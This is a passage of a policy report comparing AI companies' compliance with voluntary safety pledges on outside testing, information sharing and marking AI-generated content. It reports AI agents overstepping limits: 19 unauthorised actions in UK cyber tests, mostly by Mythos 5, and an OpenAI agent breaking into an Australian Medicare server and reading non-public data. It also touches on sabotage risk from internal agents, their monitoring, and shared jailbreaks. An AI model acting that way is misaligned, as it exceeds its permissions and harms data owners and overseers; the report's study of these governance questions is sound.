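The White House clause doesn't define "independent". The Future of Life Institute defined it as having no financial or governance ties to the company. Some of OpenAI's testers might not meet that standard. OpenAI listed only METR and the two government institutes as having no financial ties to it, leaving out Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio. It offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results. Google also pays testers for their time and reported similar protections.

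Few organisations could afford to do weeks of specialist work unpaid, so payment alone is a poor reason to dismiss a tester. It is more worrying if a tester depends on one customer and hopes for another contract. OpenAI listed the testers that had no material commercial dependency on it, which were again METR and the two government institutes. Anthropic and Meta did not answer the question about independence.

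#### What the testers could see

OpenAI and Meta gave some outsiders a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse harmful requests. This matters because a refusal can hide what a model is able to do. If a chatbot refuses to discuss a virus, the tester learns that its safeguard worked once but not what the model could have said. OpenAI also gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards and non-public information so that the institute could test the safeguards more rigorously. Ordinary users would not have this access, and the White House clause does not entitle testers to it.

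In 2023, the companies left unclear whether outsiders would test early or final versions of a model. By 2026, outsiders sometimes tested both. OpenAI gave its testers early versions of GPT-5.5 and the final release candidates. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's red teamers generally used an earlier helpful-only version because refusals would have lowered the model's scores. An early version can be better for measuring dangerous knowledge, but testers need the final version to check whether the released safeguards work.

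Google told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of safety tests, and that it had not mentioned them in the model card. Under its safety framework, Google considered the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, its last "new" flagship. The White House clause also covers only "new" models, so a company could use the same reasoning to test a long series of updates less thoroughly. Google did commission outside tests of 3.1 Pro, however.

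#### Testing before internal use

The White House clause covers public releases, so a company can let its whole staff use a model before any outsider has examined it. OpenAI reported that its outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after broad internal deployment, while Meta reported the opposite order for Muse Spark.

The order matters more as models become more capable. In its answers, OpenAI acknowledged that a model with strong hacking skills could pose a risk inside the company, for example by sabotaging research, if it also had the tendency and enough autonomy to do so. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents for such behaviour. The 2023 drafters were probably thinking of risks to the public, and their wording does not protect against an accident before launch.

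#### Who controls publication

A year into the pledge, Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, complained to Transformer that "we don't actually know the results" of companies' red teaming. The companies have since published many more results, but they still decide what to release.

Once a model is public, OpenAI lets testers publish freely about it if they tested the public version. A confidentiality agreement covers anything they learned before the release, and they need OpenAI's approval to publish it. OpenAI pointed out that METR had published a report after such a review and had said the review did not change its conclusions. OpenAI decides what goes in its system cards, but it shows testers its summaries so they can check the facts. The two government institutes among the testers sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private.

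Google publishes its own high-level summaries of what outsiders found and also keeps the final say. Anthropic reported that testers can publish after a review and that it also writes its own summary. None of the three companies that answered the question chose the questionnaire's stricter option, which was to promise in advance to publish an independent report without redactions.

Companies have a good reason to keep some control, since a detailed report on a model's knowledge of weapons could help people who want to cause harm. But the same control would let a company leave out an embarrassing finding that would be safe to publish, and an outsider reading the system card usually cannot tell which has happened. The Future of Life Institute also checked whether companies had hired independent experts to review their internal safety evaluations, and found no mention of this at any of the nine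 companies it assessed.

These arrangements differ mostly because the clause doesn't mention them. All four companies make general-purpose models with broadly similar risks, so their products don't seem to require different rules on publication.

### When Anthropic left out a government tester

In September 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute was the only outside tester Anthropic had named in its answer about Opus 4.7. It had also tested the previous model, Mythos 5, even though access to that model was likewise restricted to selected US organisations.

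Weeks earlier, the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during its cyber tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledged failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour, and paused some external cyber evaluations. This may explain why Anthropic left the institute out, but Ticong found no stated reason. The British government said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic.

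The decision broke neither pledge as written. Anthropic reports that it ran most evaluations of the two 5.1 versions itself, but that outside evaluators also tested the model and informed its decision to launch. The White House clause requires independent experts but does not name any, so a company may replace one with another. Mythos 5.1 was also arguably not a "public" release, although Fable 5.1, which uses the same underlying model, was. The Seoul commitments require companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

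Losing access before release still mattered. The institute had previously received models at several stages of development, and Anthropic had changed its defences in response to the institute's findings. Testing after release can still uncover flaws, but by then users already have the model.

### Seoul signatories that reported no outside tests

Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu AI, told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no independent testing of dangerous capabilities before release. The institute found no public mention of such testing at Mistral AI, and xAI's system card for Grok 4.1 did not specify any. In that card, xAI relied largely on benchmarks, including question sets on biology and cybersecurity.

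Z.ai, Mistral and xAI had all agreed in Seoul to internal and external red teaming for severe and novel threats. The wording is loose enough that a company could run a short test or publish a vague report and still claim to comply, but it could not easily make that claim without outside testers. Z.ai could still reply that outsiders tested its model after release, since the Seoul text sets no date for red teaming, or that the model did not match the most advanced ones and so fell outside the commitments. Z.ai's plain "no" is at least more informative than the silence of Mistral and xAI, which may have used outsiders without saying so.

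## What firms reported about information sharing

The information-sharing clause in the White House pledge is loose enough that a signatory could argue it complied by joining a government consortium, warning competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, letting government testers use unreleased models, or publishing papers about its work. These channels differ in who receives the information and in whether the company has to reveal anything that was not already public.

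| Channel | Who receives the information | What it carries | Must anything non-public pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute Consortium | Members and the institute | Unclear | No |
| Frontier Model Forum, before March 2025 | Researchers at other member companies | Briefings on what members had published | No |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, since March 2025 | Member companies | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Apparently not, since sharing is voluntary |
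| Model-access agreements | A US government institute | Use of the models themselves | Yes, whenever the institute tests an unreleased model |
| Publication | Everyone | Papers, system cards, sometimes model weights | No |

### The consortium that every signatory joined

All 16 signatories belonged to the consortium of the US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST that tested AI models. Wang and colleagues counted this as membership of a forum, which is the firmest duty in the clause. They did not count it as evidence that a company shared information about risks, because it was unclear whether anyone did so there. They also did not count it as sharing with the government, even though a government body had set up the consortium. For that, they required companies to share non-public information, and they found no evidence that any had done so with the government through the consortium.

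This seems a fair reading of the clause. A company that helps write testing guidelines has joined a forum for shared standards, but it has not warned anyone about a flaw. All the signatories met the duty in the same way, so it does not distinguish Anthropic from Palantir.

Wang and colleagues also did not count several other kinds of contact with the government as information sharing, including sales of AI systems to agencies, executives' testimony to Congress, and investigations by regulators. An investigation may uncover non-public information, but companies usually have little choice about handing over documents to a regulator.

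### What the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share

In July 2023, the Frontier Model Forum's founders promised secure channels for sharing information, but its members did not sign an agreement to use them until March 2025. In the meantime, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum experimented with briefings on members' publications. It helped notify researchers at the other companies about several jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) published by Anthropic and threat reports published by OpenAI. Such notices are most useful if they arrive before publication or add details that the public version omits, but the Forum does not say whether these did either.

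Wang and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2024, credited seven companies with belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, largely because they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. That was generous, since the forum's members had not yet signed their information-sharing agreement.

The agreement covers three kinds of information. The first is flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or ways to poison training data. The second is threats from people who try to break into or manipulate models. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking, or the ability to act autonomously. Only member companies receive the information, and they may use it only for listed purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) includes improving safeguards, designing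 safety tests and preparing for incidents among the permitted uses.

Suppose Anthropic finds a prompt that gets several chatbots to explain how to make a nerve agent. It could send the prompt to Google through the Forum, and Google could check whether the prompt also works on Gemini and train Gemini to refuse it. Google could not use the prompt for work unrelated to safety or security.

The agreement is narrower than the White House clause, which covers "trust and safety risks" in general. If a company discovered that its model discriminates against job applicants, the finding probably wouldn't fit any of the Forum's categories. The Forum argues that the narrow scope brings together the teams that can fix a problem and spares them many irrelevant reports. That is a good reason to limit this channel, but it leaves companies without a channel for the other risks the clause covers.

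It is also unclear whether the agreement obliges anyone to share. The Forum calls it voluntary and says it "enables" members to share. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online discussion forum, points out that the full text is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum will enforce it. As far as outsiders can tell, a company could receive its competitors' warnings without sending any and remain a member in good standing.

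In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of the agreed kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used it to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, such as questions about biology that a student or a terrorist might ask. The members probably did share information, since their lawyers and experts had spent about a year working out the terms. But the Forum did not publish the number of warnings, the companies that sent them, or an example of a flaw that a warning had helped to fix, so readers cannot tell whether Meta sent as much as Anthropic.

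Membership has not grown since the agreement. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, listed the same six companies in testimony that June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ten of the 16 White House signatories are therefore not members, including Cohere and Nvidia, and neither are Seoul signatories such as xAI and Mistral AI. If Anthropic's nerve agent prompt also worked on Cohere's model, Cohere would not learn of it through this channel. The Forum plans a trial with other developers of frontier models and is exploring ways to share information with governments.

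#### Warnings about copied models

The most specific public example of sharing between competitors concerns distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The web article *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in April 2026 that they were using the Forum to combat distillation by Chinese developers. They were sharing detection methods and information about users who broke their terms of service.

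There is a safety argument for this, because a copied model may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. But the companies also have money at stake. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* says a distilled model could reach 80 to 90 percent of the original's performance with much less computing power, which could speed up price competition. The case is good evidence that competitors can exchange sensitive information when they all stand to lose business, but weaker evidence that a company would tell its competitors about a flaw that embarrasses it.

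### Giving the US government access to models

OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements let the institute use their models directly to assess risks. On this basis, Wang and colleagues credited only these two companies with sharing information with the government.

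The institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), renegotiated the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. A spokesperson confirmed that the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements were still in force, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST's announcement does not mention Meta or Amazon.

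Under these agreements, a developer often gives CAISI a version of its model with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI's staff, sometimes joined by experts from other agencies, test what the model can do in areas that matter to national security, in classified settings if necessary. The agreements also support information sharing and are meant to lead companies to improve their products voluntarily.

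This kind of access is much better evidence of sharing than consortium membership, because the government learns something the public does not know and does not have to rely on the company's own account of its model. But a company may know of dangers that CAISI would not discover by examining a model, such as an attempt to steal its weights or an accident during training, and it would still have to decide whether to report them.

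Since then, the public has learned less about what happens to this information. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that the centre had been renamed CAISSI, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not released it by September. Outsiders therefore have fewer ways to find out what companies share with the government, though this doesn't mean that companies share less than they did.

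A government can also limit what firms share with other governments. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before British testers did.

### Whether Meta's publications count

Meta would benefit most if publishing information counted as sharing it under the clause, because it has published test methods for its Llama models and let anyone download the models. The clause does not say that sharing has to be private, and anyone can read a public paper, including companies such as Cohere that the Forum leaves out. A government can also test a downloaded model for as long as it likes, without an agreement or the developer's permission.

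Wang and colleagues did not credit Meta with sharing information with the government, because they required the information to be non-public. This rule makes sense because the White House pledge has a separate clause on public reports, and the clause on information sharing would add little if the same reports satisfied both. The information-sharing clause also covers some information that is unsafe to publish, such as a working jailbreak, which would help criminals as much as it would help competitors block it. A company that shares only what it can safely publish would therefore leave out many of the most important warnings.

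Publication can also come too late for a company to fix a danger. Once Meta had released a Llama model for download, a government could examine it thoroughly, but so could everyone else, and Meta could not recall the copies. Under an access agreement, the government may learn of a danger while the company can still fix it.

Meta's membership of the Frontier Model Forum is a better argument, at least since the March 2025 agreement. It would cover sharing with five competitors but not with governments.

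The Future of Life Institute uses the term less strictly than Wang and colleagues. Its "Information Sharing" category has ten indicators, including whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its chatbot and whether it answers the institute's survey. Only one indicator mentions notifying governments in its title. A company could therefore do well in this category mainly by being open with the public, and its grade reveals little about whether it warns anyone in private.

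### How OpenAI told Australia about a breach

Early on 19 June 2026, local time, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent, a model that can carry out tasks by itself, was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what happened next from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

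OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of past training and testing runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It explained how the agent had run commands on the server without a password, and which kinds of files the agent had read. It said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information, and offered the agency a briefing.

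OpenAI's email went to an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found it about a day and a half later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

Almost 12 weeks passed between the breach and the email. OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for most of the first eight weeks, which was a failure of monitoring rather than of sharing. But it then waited at least four weeks after its security team had recorded the incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that summarises OpenAI's explanation, the company wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account. OpenAI conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.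 In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay, as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*.

A two-line warning in August, followed by a full report, would have let the agency start protecting its website while OpenAI investigated. The Frontier Model Forum had warned in May that reports can be unreliable if a deadline forces companies to write them before they have analysed what went wrong, and OpenAI would have needed some time to establish that the agent had probably not seen patient records. But the agency did not need that finding to act. Its staff could still confirm the flaw in September, so someone else might have used it in the meantime.

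The delay arguably did not break the White House clause, which sets no deadline and names no recipient. OpenAI would have only a weak argument that the clause did not apply. The clause mentions only information sharing, and the Forum distinguishes this ongoing exchange about risks from incident reporting, a formal notice to an authority about a particular event. But the clause also covers dangerous capabilities, and a model that breaks into a government server without being told to has surely demonstrated one. Some later laws set deadlines for reporting incidents.

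The choice of inbox is also partly a problem with how the pledges were drafted. The Forum's brief warns that open-ended mandates can lead to too little sharing when nobody is clearly responsible for receiving the information. A pledge could require each government to name a contact and each company to use it. Still, even without such a pledge, OpenAI should have known that a breach of a national health agency called for more than an email to a public tip line.

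### What OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about encryption

In December 2026 the same clause produced a much better result, as far as outsiders can judge. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

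The government had already confirmed that the companies passed on a warning, so outsiders don't have to take their word for it. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that on 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use.

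Outsiders have to take the companies' word that they shared information promptly because, as The Rupture Brief noted, the companies will not publish the exact dates of their discoveries. Outsiders can calculate the delay for the Medicare breach because Albanese gave the dates of the breach and the email, and OpenAI disclosed that it had discovered the breach in mid-August, as Bot Mutiny recounts.

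The companies also restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. This is easy to defend because a published method could help attackers while organisations switch to newer encryption that does not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves expect to finish switching only in the first half of 2027. The case for hiding the dates is weaker, although the dates might help a foreign government estimate how soon its own models could find the same flaws.

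The joint statement does not say whether the companies warned other governments or AI developers before December. The White House clause covers sharing with both but lets each signatory choose the recipients. With a secret this sensitive, a company could reasonably tell one government first and let it decide who else should know.

### Which sharing happened out of sight

The best evidence of private sharing comes from the recipients. The US government confirmed that it had received the warning about cryptography, CAISI has reported how many evaluations it has completed, and Services Australia's records include the email from OpenAI. The details may be secret in each case, but there is little doubt that something non-public was shared.

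The evidence for information sharing within the Frontier Model Forum is less direct. The Forum is its members' own association, and it reports on all six companies together. Sharing has probably happened, but a reader cannot tell which companies took part or how often.

Many of the other signatories have no known channel for sharing non-public information with the government. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence by the end of 2024 that any signatory besides OpenAI and Anthropic had shared such information. Of the other 14, CAISI's announcement in May 2026 added only Google and Microsoft. Adobe or Salesforce may have warned officials privately, but there is less reason to assume this of them than of a silent company that has signed an access agreement, because nothing suggests that they share such information.

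### What the reasons for silence explain

Security is the best reason for keeping the content of a warning from the public. It justifies secrecy about a working jailbreak or a method for breaking encryption. It does not explain why the Forum publishes no count of the warnings its members exchange, since a criminal could not use the number. It also does not explain silence towards the US government, which can test models in classified settings.

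Antitrust law is a more plausible reason for silence between competitors. If two companies tell each other what their unreleased models can do, they may also reveal their plans for future products, and a regulator might suspect them of coordinating. The Forum designed its legal and technical arrangements partly to comply with antitrust law, which probably helps explain why the agreement took so long and why it limits what recipients may do with the information. Antitrust law is a poor excuse for the Forum's six members now that they have a channel designed for sharing this information. It also has little bearing on whether a company warns a government, which is not a competitor.

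The Forum's brief says that fear of regulatory penalties, legal liability and losing a competitive advantage also discourages sharing. It recommends that taking part in a sharing forum not trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would otherwise hold back. This may be right for early signs of trouble, but if the rule were too broad, a company could mention a serious incident in a confidential forum and never tell the authorities. These fears might also explain a delay like the one in Australia, though there is no evidence that they influenced OpenAI.

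Confidentiality covers information that a company has promised to protect, such as a warning from another member of the Forum. The September version of the White House clause allows for such promises. A company may be unable to reveal what it knows, but it can often say that it gave a warning, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December without naming any of the affected algorithms.

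## What firms reported about marking AI-generated content

The White House clause on marking lets companies choose their method, and signatories have used three: signed metadata attached to a file, an invisible watermark in the content, and a visible label. A mark helps the public only if the company applies it, it stays with the image as people share it, and viewers either see it or can check for it. The clause addresses all these steps but sets no standard for any of them, so companies stopped at different steps and could all cite it.

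### How the three methods work

Suppose someone uses a chatbot to make a fake photograph of a flooded polling station. If the chatbot's developer uses Content Credentials, its software attaches a record of which tool made the image and when. It also signs the record with a code that only the developer can produce and that stops matching if anyone alters the record. A journalist with a program that reads the C2PA standard can confirm that the record came from the developer. The journalist still has to read the record to see whether an AI tool made the image, because camera makers and news organisations attach Content Credentials to real photographs too.

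According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the record can disappear when someone uploads or downloads the image, resizes it, converts it to another format or takes a screenshot. The polling station picture could lose its record the first time somebody shares it, even if nobody means to hide anything. People therefore can't tell from a missing record whether AI made the image.

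An invisible watermark is harder to lose than metadata. Google DeepMind's SynthID changes the pixels of an image or the frequencies of a recording in ways people cannot perceive. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining SynthID* that a matching detector should still find this signal after cropping, compression, filtering or a screenshot. If it does, a model that uses SynthID probably generated or edited the file. The signal carries less detail than metadata, and it does not distinguish an invented scene from a real photograph with a lamp post removed.

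Heavy editing or compression can still destroy the watermark, and an audio clip may be too short for the detector to find it. Some changes are too small to mark. Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) gives the example of using AI to recolour a small flower in the background of a photo. Very rarely, the detector finds a watermark in a file that never had one.

People can read a visible label without software, so it can reach those who would never think to check. It is also the weakest proof of the three, because a forger can crop the label out of a fake or add one to a genuine photograph to discredit it.

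### What the companies mark

The table gives the latest evidence for the eight White House signatories whose models produced audio or images at the end of 2024. "Yes" means that Wang and colleagues found enough public evidence to credit the company.

| Company | Evidence from | Images and video | Audio | Tool for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2026 | SynthID | SynthID | Public detector |
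| OpenAI | 2026 | Content Credentials; SynthID on images | SynthID | Public tool for images and audio |
| Apple | 2026 | Metadata on edited photos; SynthID on most images | None found in 2024 | Sends users to Google's detector |
| Meta | 2024–2026 | Visible label, invisible watermark and metadata on photorealistic images | A watermarking technique for speech | Said it was building tools |
| Amazon | 2024 | Watermark on all images and videos from Nova | Nova produced no audio | Detection of its own watermarks |
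| Adobe | 2024 | Content Credentials | Creators can add Content Credentials | Public tool for Content Credentials |
| Microsoft | 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stability AI | 2024 | Yes | No | Yes |

OpenAI did more than the clause required. In 2024 it began adding Content Credentials to images from DALL-E 3, which the clause arguably exempted, and later to videos from Sora. It added SynthID to images in May 2026 and to audio in July. The Future of Life Institute's summer index still listed only metadata for OpenAI's images, although OpenAI had added SynthID to them two weeks before the index's cut-off date.

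Apple signed much later, in July 2024. At the end of that year, Wang and colleagues found that it intended to label AI-generated images in their metadata, but they found no evidence that it had started. Apple was the only one of the eight companies they did not credit for any part of the clause. It had not necessarily broken its promise, though, because the duty to mark starts only once a company has a marking system.

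By June 2026 Apple was adding metadata to photos edited with generative AI, according to MacStories' *Three Features Coming to Photos This Fall via Apple Intelligence*. That month Apple (2026) promised to add hidden SynthID watermarks to these photos and to pictures from Image Playground, its image generator. In October, Chawake (2026) reported in *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images* that the watermark was coming with that update. Apple and OpenAI both adopted a competitor's watermark for images instead of building their own. If more companies can do this, signatories will find it harder to excuse unmarked images by saying their own systems are unfinished.

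Some of the credits that Wang and colleagues gave for audio are generous. They credited Meta for publishing AudioSeal, a technique for watermarking AI-generated speech, but the clause is about marking all the speech that Meta's products generate. They also credited Adobe for a web app that lets creators attach Content Credentials to their own images, audio and video, though the clause covers content that the signatory's own AI systems create. Adobe has a better claim for images, since its own AI system, Firefly, supports Content Credentials.

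### Whether the mark stays attached

Metadata alone satisfies the clause, so from 2024 until May 2026 OpenAI could comply by marking its images in a way that a screenshot would remove. OpenAI now calls metadata "not foolproof" and also uses SynthID watermarks. A journalist with only a screenshot of the fake polling station could therefore probably still learn that the image came from OpenAI's tools, but not when it was made.

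Keeping metadata attached also depends on companies that did not make the image. In 2026 OpenAI joined a C2PA programme that gives platforms a trusted way to read and pass along its Content Credentials, but a platform can still strip them. The White House clause puts duties only on the company whose model made the content, not on the platform where people see it. A signatory can therefore keep its promise by attaching metadata to every image, even if few viewers receive that metadata.

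### Whether users see it

The clause is meant to help users understand whether content is AI-generated, but most of these marks are invisible, so viewers have to suspect that content is AI-generated before they look for one. Meta is the clearest exception. According to the Future of Life Institute, it puts both hidden marks and a visible "Imagined with AI" label on photorealistic images from its assistant.

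OpenAI has put visible watermarks on Sora videos, but it adds them to images only if the user asks. Its help page suggests a prompt for this, but someone making a deceptive image, such as a fake photo of a flooded polling station, is unlikely to use it.

On Google's services, the "About this image" feature shows whether a picture contains SynthID, and Google has built checks into its Gemini app and Chrome browser. Viewers still have to seek out these checks, but they don't have to visit a separate website, as Apple's users do. WinFuture's *iOS-Fotos* (2026) pointed out that the iPhone has no function for reading the watermark that Apple adds. Apple's support page *Skapa originalbilder med Image Playground på datorn* refers people to Google's detector instead.

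There are good reasons not to put a visible label on everything. Someone who uses AI to remove a stranger from a wedding photo would not want a label across the picture, and viewers might wrongly conclude that the wedding never happened. These reasons are much weaker for a photorealistic scene that a model generated from scratch. Meta's narrower rule, which applies the visible label to photorealistic images made with its AI, seems a sensible compromise.

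### Whether outsiders can check

The clause requires detection tools but does not say who may use them. Google and OpenAI both offered restricted tools first and public ones later. In 2025 Google gave its SynthID Detector to selected journalists, media professionals and researchers. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced the public version in October 2026. Ordinary users could already check files in the Gemini app, and had done so 50 million times by May.

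Google's public SynthID Detector accepts images, video and audio from anyone who signs in. It has daily limits, and its terms ban automated bulk checks (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). These restrictions can make it harder for a forger to test thousands of edits until one removes the watermark, but they also make the detector less useful to an election monitor with thousands of pictures to check.

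OpenAI followed its 2023 internal classifier with a research preview in 2024 and a public checking tool in May 2026. The tool checks for SynthID and Content Credentials. In July, OpenAI extended it to audio and let developers build the checks into their own software. OpenAI does not list video among the supported formats, though it has offered a video generator.

Neither detector can show that a person made an image. At launch, Google's detector covered media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, reported that it would work with Apple's models "soon". OpenAI's detector finds only OpenAI's own signals. Both tools would find nothing if the fake polling station image came from a model outside both systems, or if it came from an OpenAI model and lost both marks. OpenAI's tool rightly draws no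 firm conclusion when it finds no signal.

Adobe's tool, Verify, instead checks whether a Content Credential came from a known source, so it can cover many companies' images, but it doesn't work once the metadata is gone. Amazon offered developers a way to detect the watermark of its older Titan image generator, and at the end of 2024 it was rolling out an update for Nova. Meta received credit for saying that it was building tools to identify marks at scale. Such tools might help Meta label posts on its own platforms, but journalists could use them only if Meta released them. Apple has to rely on a competitor's website, but one detector that covers several companies is more convenient for the public than a separate one for each.

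A promise of public access to the tools could have prevented some of this variation. People would still have had to try several detectors, because the clause makes each company responsible only for content from its own systems.

### Companies with nothing to mark

Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic, Cohere, IBM and Inflection full scores for this clause because the firms' flagship models produced no audio or images. Such default scores helped raise the clause's average to 92 percent. Anthropic's full score is not evidence that it would have marked images if its models could make them, and it should not count as an achievement alongside Google's.

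The default was too generous in one respect. The clause also commits companies to work with industry peers and standards bodies on a framework for telling AI-generated content from other content. A company doesn't need an image generator to help with this, and the words "as appropriate" only partly excuse it from taking part. Wang and colleagues nevertheless credited Anthropic, Cohere, IBM and Inflection for this part too.

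A company can also lose its exemption by releasing a new product. Wang and colleagues apparently treated Nvidia's flagship model as having nothing to mark, but Nvidia was adding SynthID to generated media by October 2026. A reviewer who looks only at a company's flagship model could also wrongly conclude that the company has nothing to mark. The Future of Life Institute notes that Meta's downloadable Llama 4 models can't generate images, but Meta's assistant can.

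xAI cannot use this defence. It did not sign the White House pledge, but the Seoul text it signed also calls for mechanisms that help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, and its Grok chatbot generates images. The Future of Life Institute found no watermarking at xAI. The company might use marks that it has not disclosed, but it would have little reason to keep them secret, since a mark is more useful if people know to look for it.

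### Membership as evidence of compliance

Wang and colleagues credited Amazon with keeping the part of the clause about working with industry peers because it sat on the steering committee of C2PA, a standards body. Five of the other seven companies in the table also sat on the committee. The researchers credited Google for contributing to a framework on synthetic media by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers. Adobe had founded the Content Authenticity Initiative, a coalition that promotes transparency about where digital content comes from.

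These roles involve different amounts of work. Steering committee members help run the body that writes the standard, while the Content Authenticity Initiative has more than 1,500 members, and a company could presumably join it and do very little. Membership also does not fulfill the rest of the clause, because joining does not itself mark any images.

When the Brennan Center asked signatories of the Munich accord about their progress in December 2024, Stability AI cited its membership of the Content Authenticity Initiative as evidence that it was strengthening resilience across the industry. It did not describe any initiative or contribution of its own.

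A member of the initiative may well share best practices with other companies, as the accord requires, but Stability AI gave no example, such as a method it had shared or a problem it had helped another company solve. Stability AI may also have done more than its answer suggests, because Wang and colleagues credited it with marking images and having a detection tool. Sharing that tool with other signatories would have been much better evidence of cooperation than belonging to the same coalition.

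## What firms said when asked the same questions

The Brennan Center sent a request to every signatory of the Munich accord, and Stability AI cited its coalition membership in its reply. When every company receives the same request, differences in their answers don't depend on what each chose to publish unprompted, and it is obvious when a company does not reply.

A year after the first White House signing, Heikkila (2024) asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six answered (*AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, MIT Technology Review). *Tech companies nowhere near developing safe and trustworthy AI*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, quotes Merve Hickok, a lecturer there. She saw some good practices in the companies' own products but thought they fell far short on governance and protecting people's rights. Her standard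 was broader than the pledge, which did not promise to protect rights in general, so her criticism does not mean that any company broke the pledge.

### Three requests about the elections accord

Signatories of the Munich accord had three chances to report on their progress. In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to ask how they were carrying out the accord. In September the accord's website published updates from companies that chose to send them. In December the Brennan Center asked all the signatories for a statement.

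About 85 percent of the companies gave Senator Warner some information, but fewer than half sent an update to the website, and fewer than half answered the Brennan Center. Warner probably got more responses because he could embarrass a company in Congress. Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded all three times.

Companies that did respond often skipped part of the accord. On average, their reports addressed 66.4 percent of the eight commitments, so a typical report left out two or three. Even the replies to Warner, which could take any form, covered only 75 percent.

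These averages may make the companies look somewhat less forthcoming than they were. The December request listed the material the Brennan Center already had and invited updates, so a company that had already given a full account had little reason to repeat it. ElevenLabs replied in a few lines that pointed to its earlier statements and one newer post. LG AI Research described only what it had done since May, mainly free AI courses and a method for detecting AI-generated images.

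### How the Brennan Center rated the answers

The reviewers gave each answer one of three ratings: commitment met, partly met, or not met. Missing answers counted as not met. Where a commitment could not reasonably apply to a company's products, they marked it "not applicable". They then combined each company's best ratings from the three rounds, so a brief answer in one round did not cancel a full answer in another.

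To get the top rating on a commitment, a company had to describe specific actions that covered most of the examples the accord gives for it. On educating the public, Google wrote in its website update that it supported media literacy efforts, which the reviewers rated as partly met. Its letter to Warner described election information panels, a €25 million investment and support for a fact-checking fund, and received the top rating. The ratings differed because Google reported more in the letter, though it may have done the same work in both cases.

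Even the better answer is unclear. The Brennan Center's main analysis describes the €25 million as a contribution to the fact-checking fund, but its appendix calls it an investment in media literacy programmes. Its reviewers took companies' statements as true and did not check the claim.

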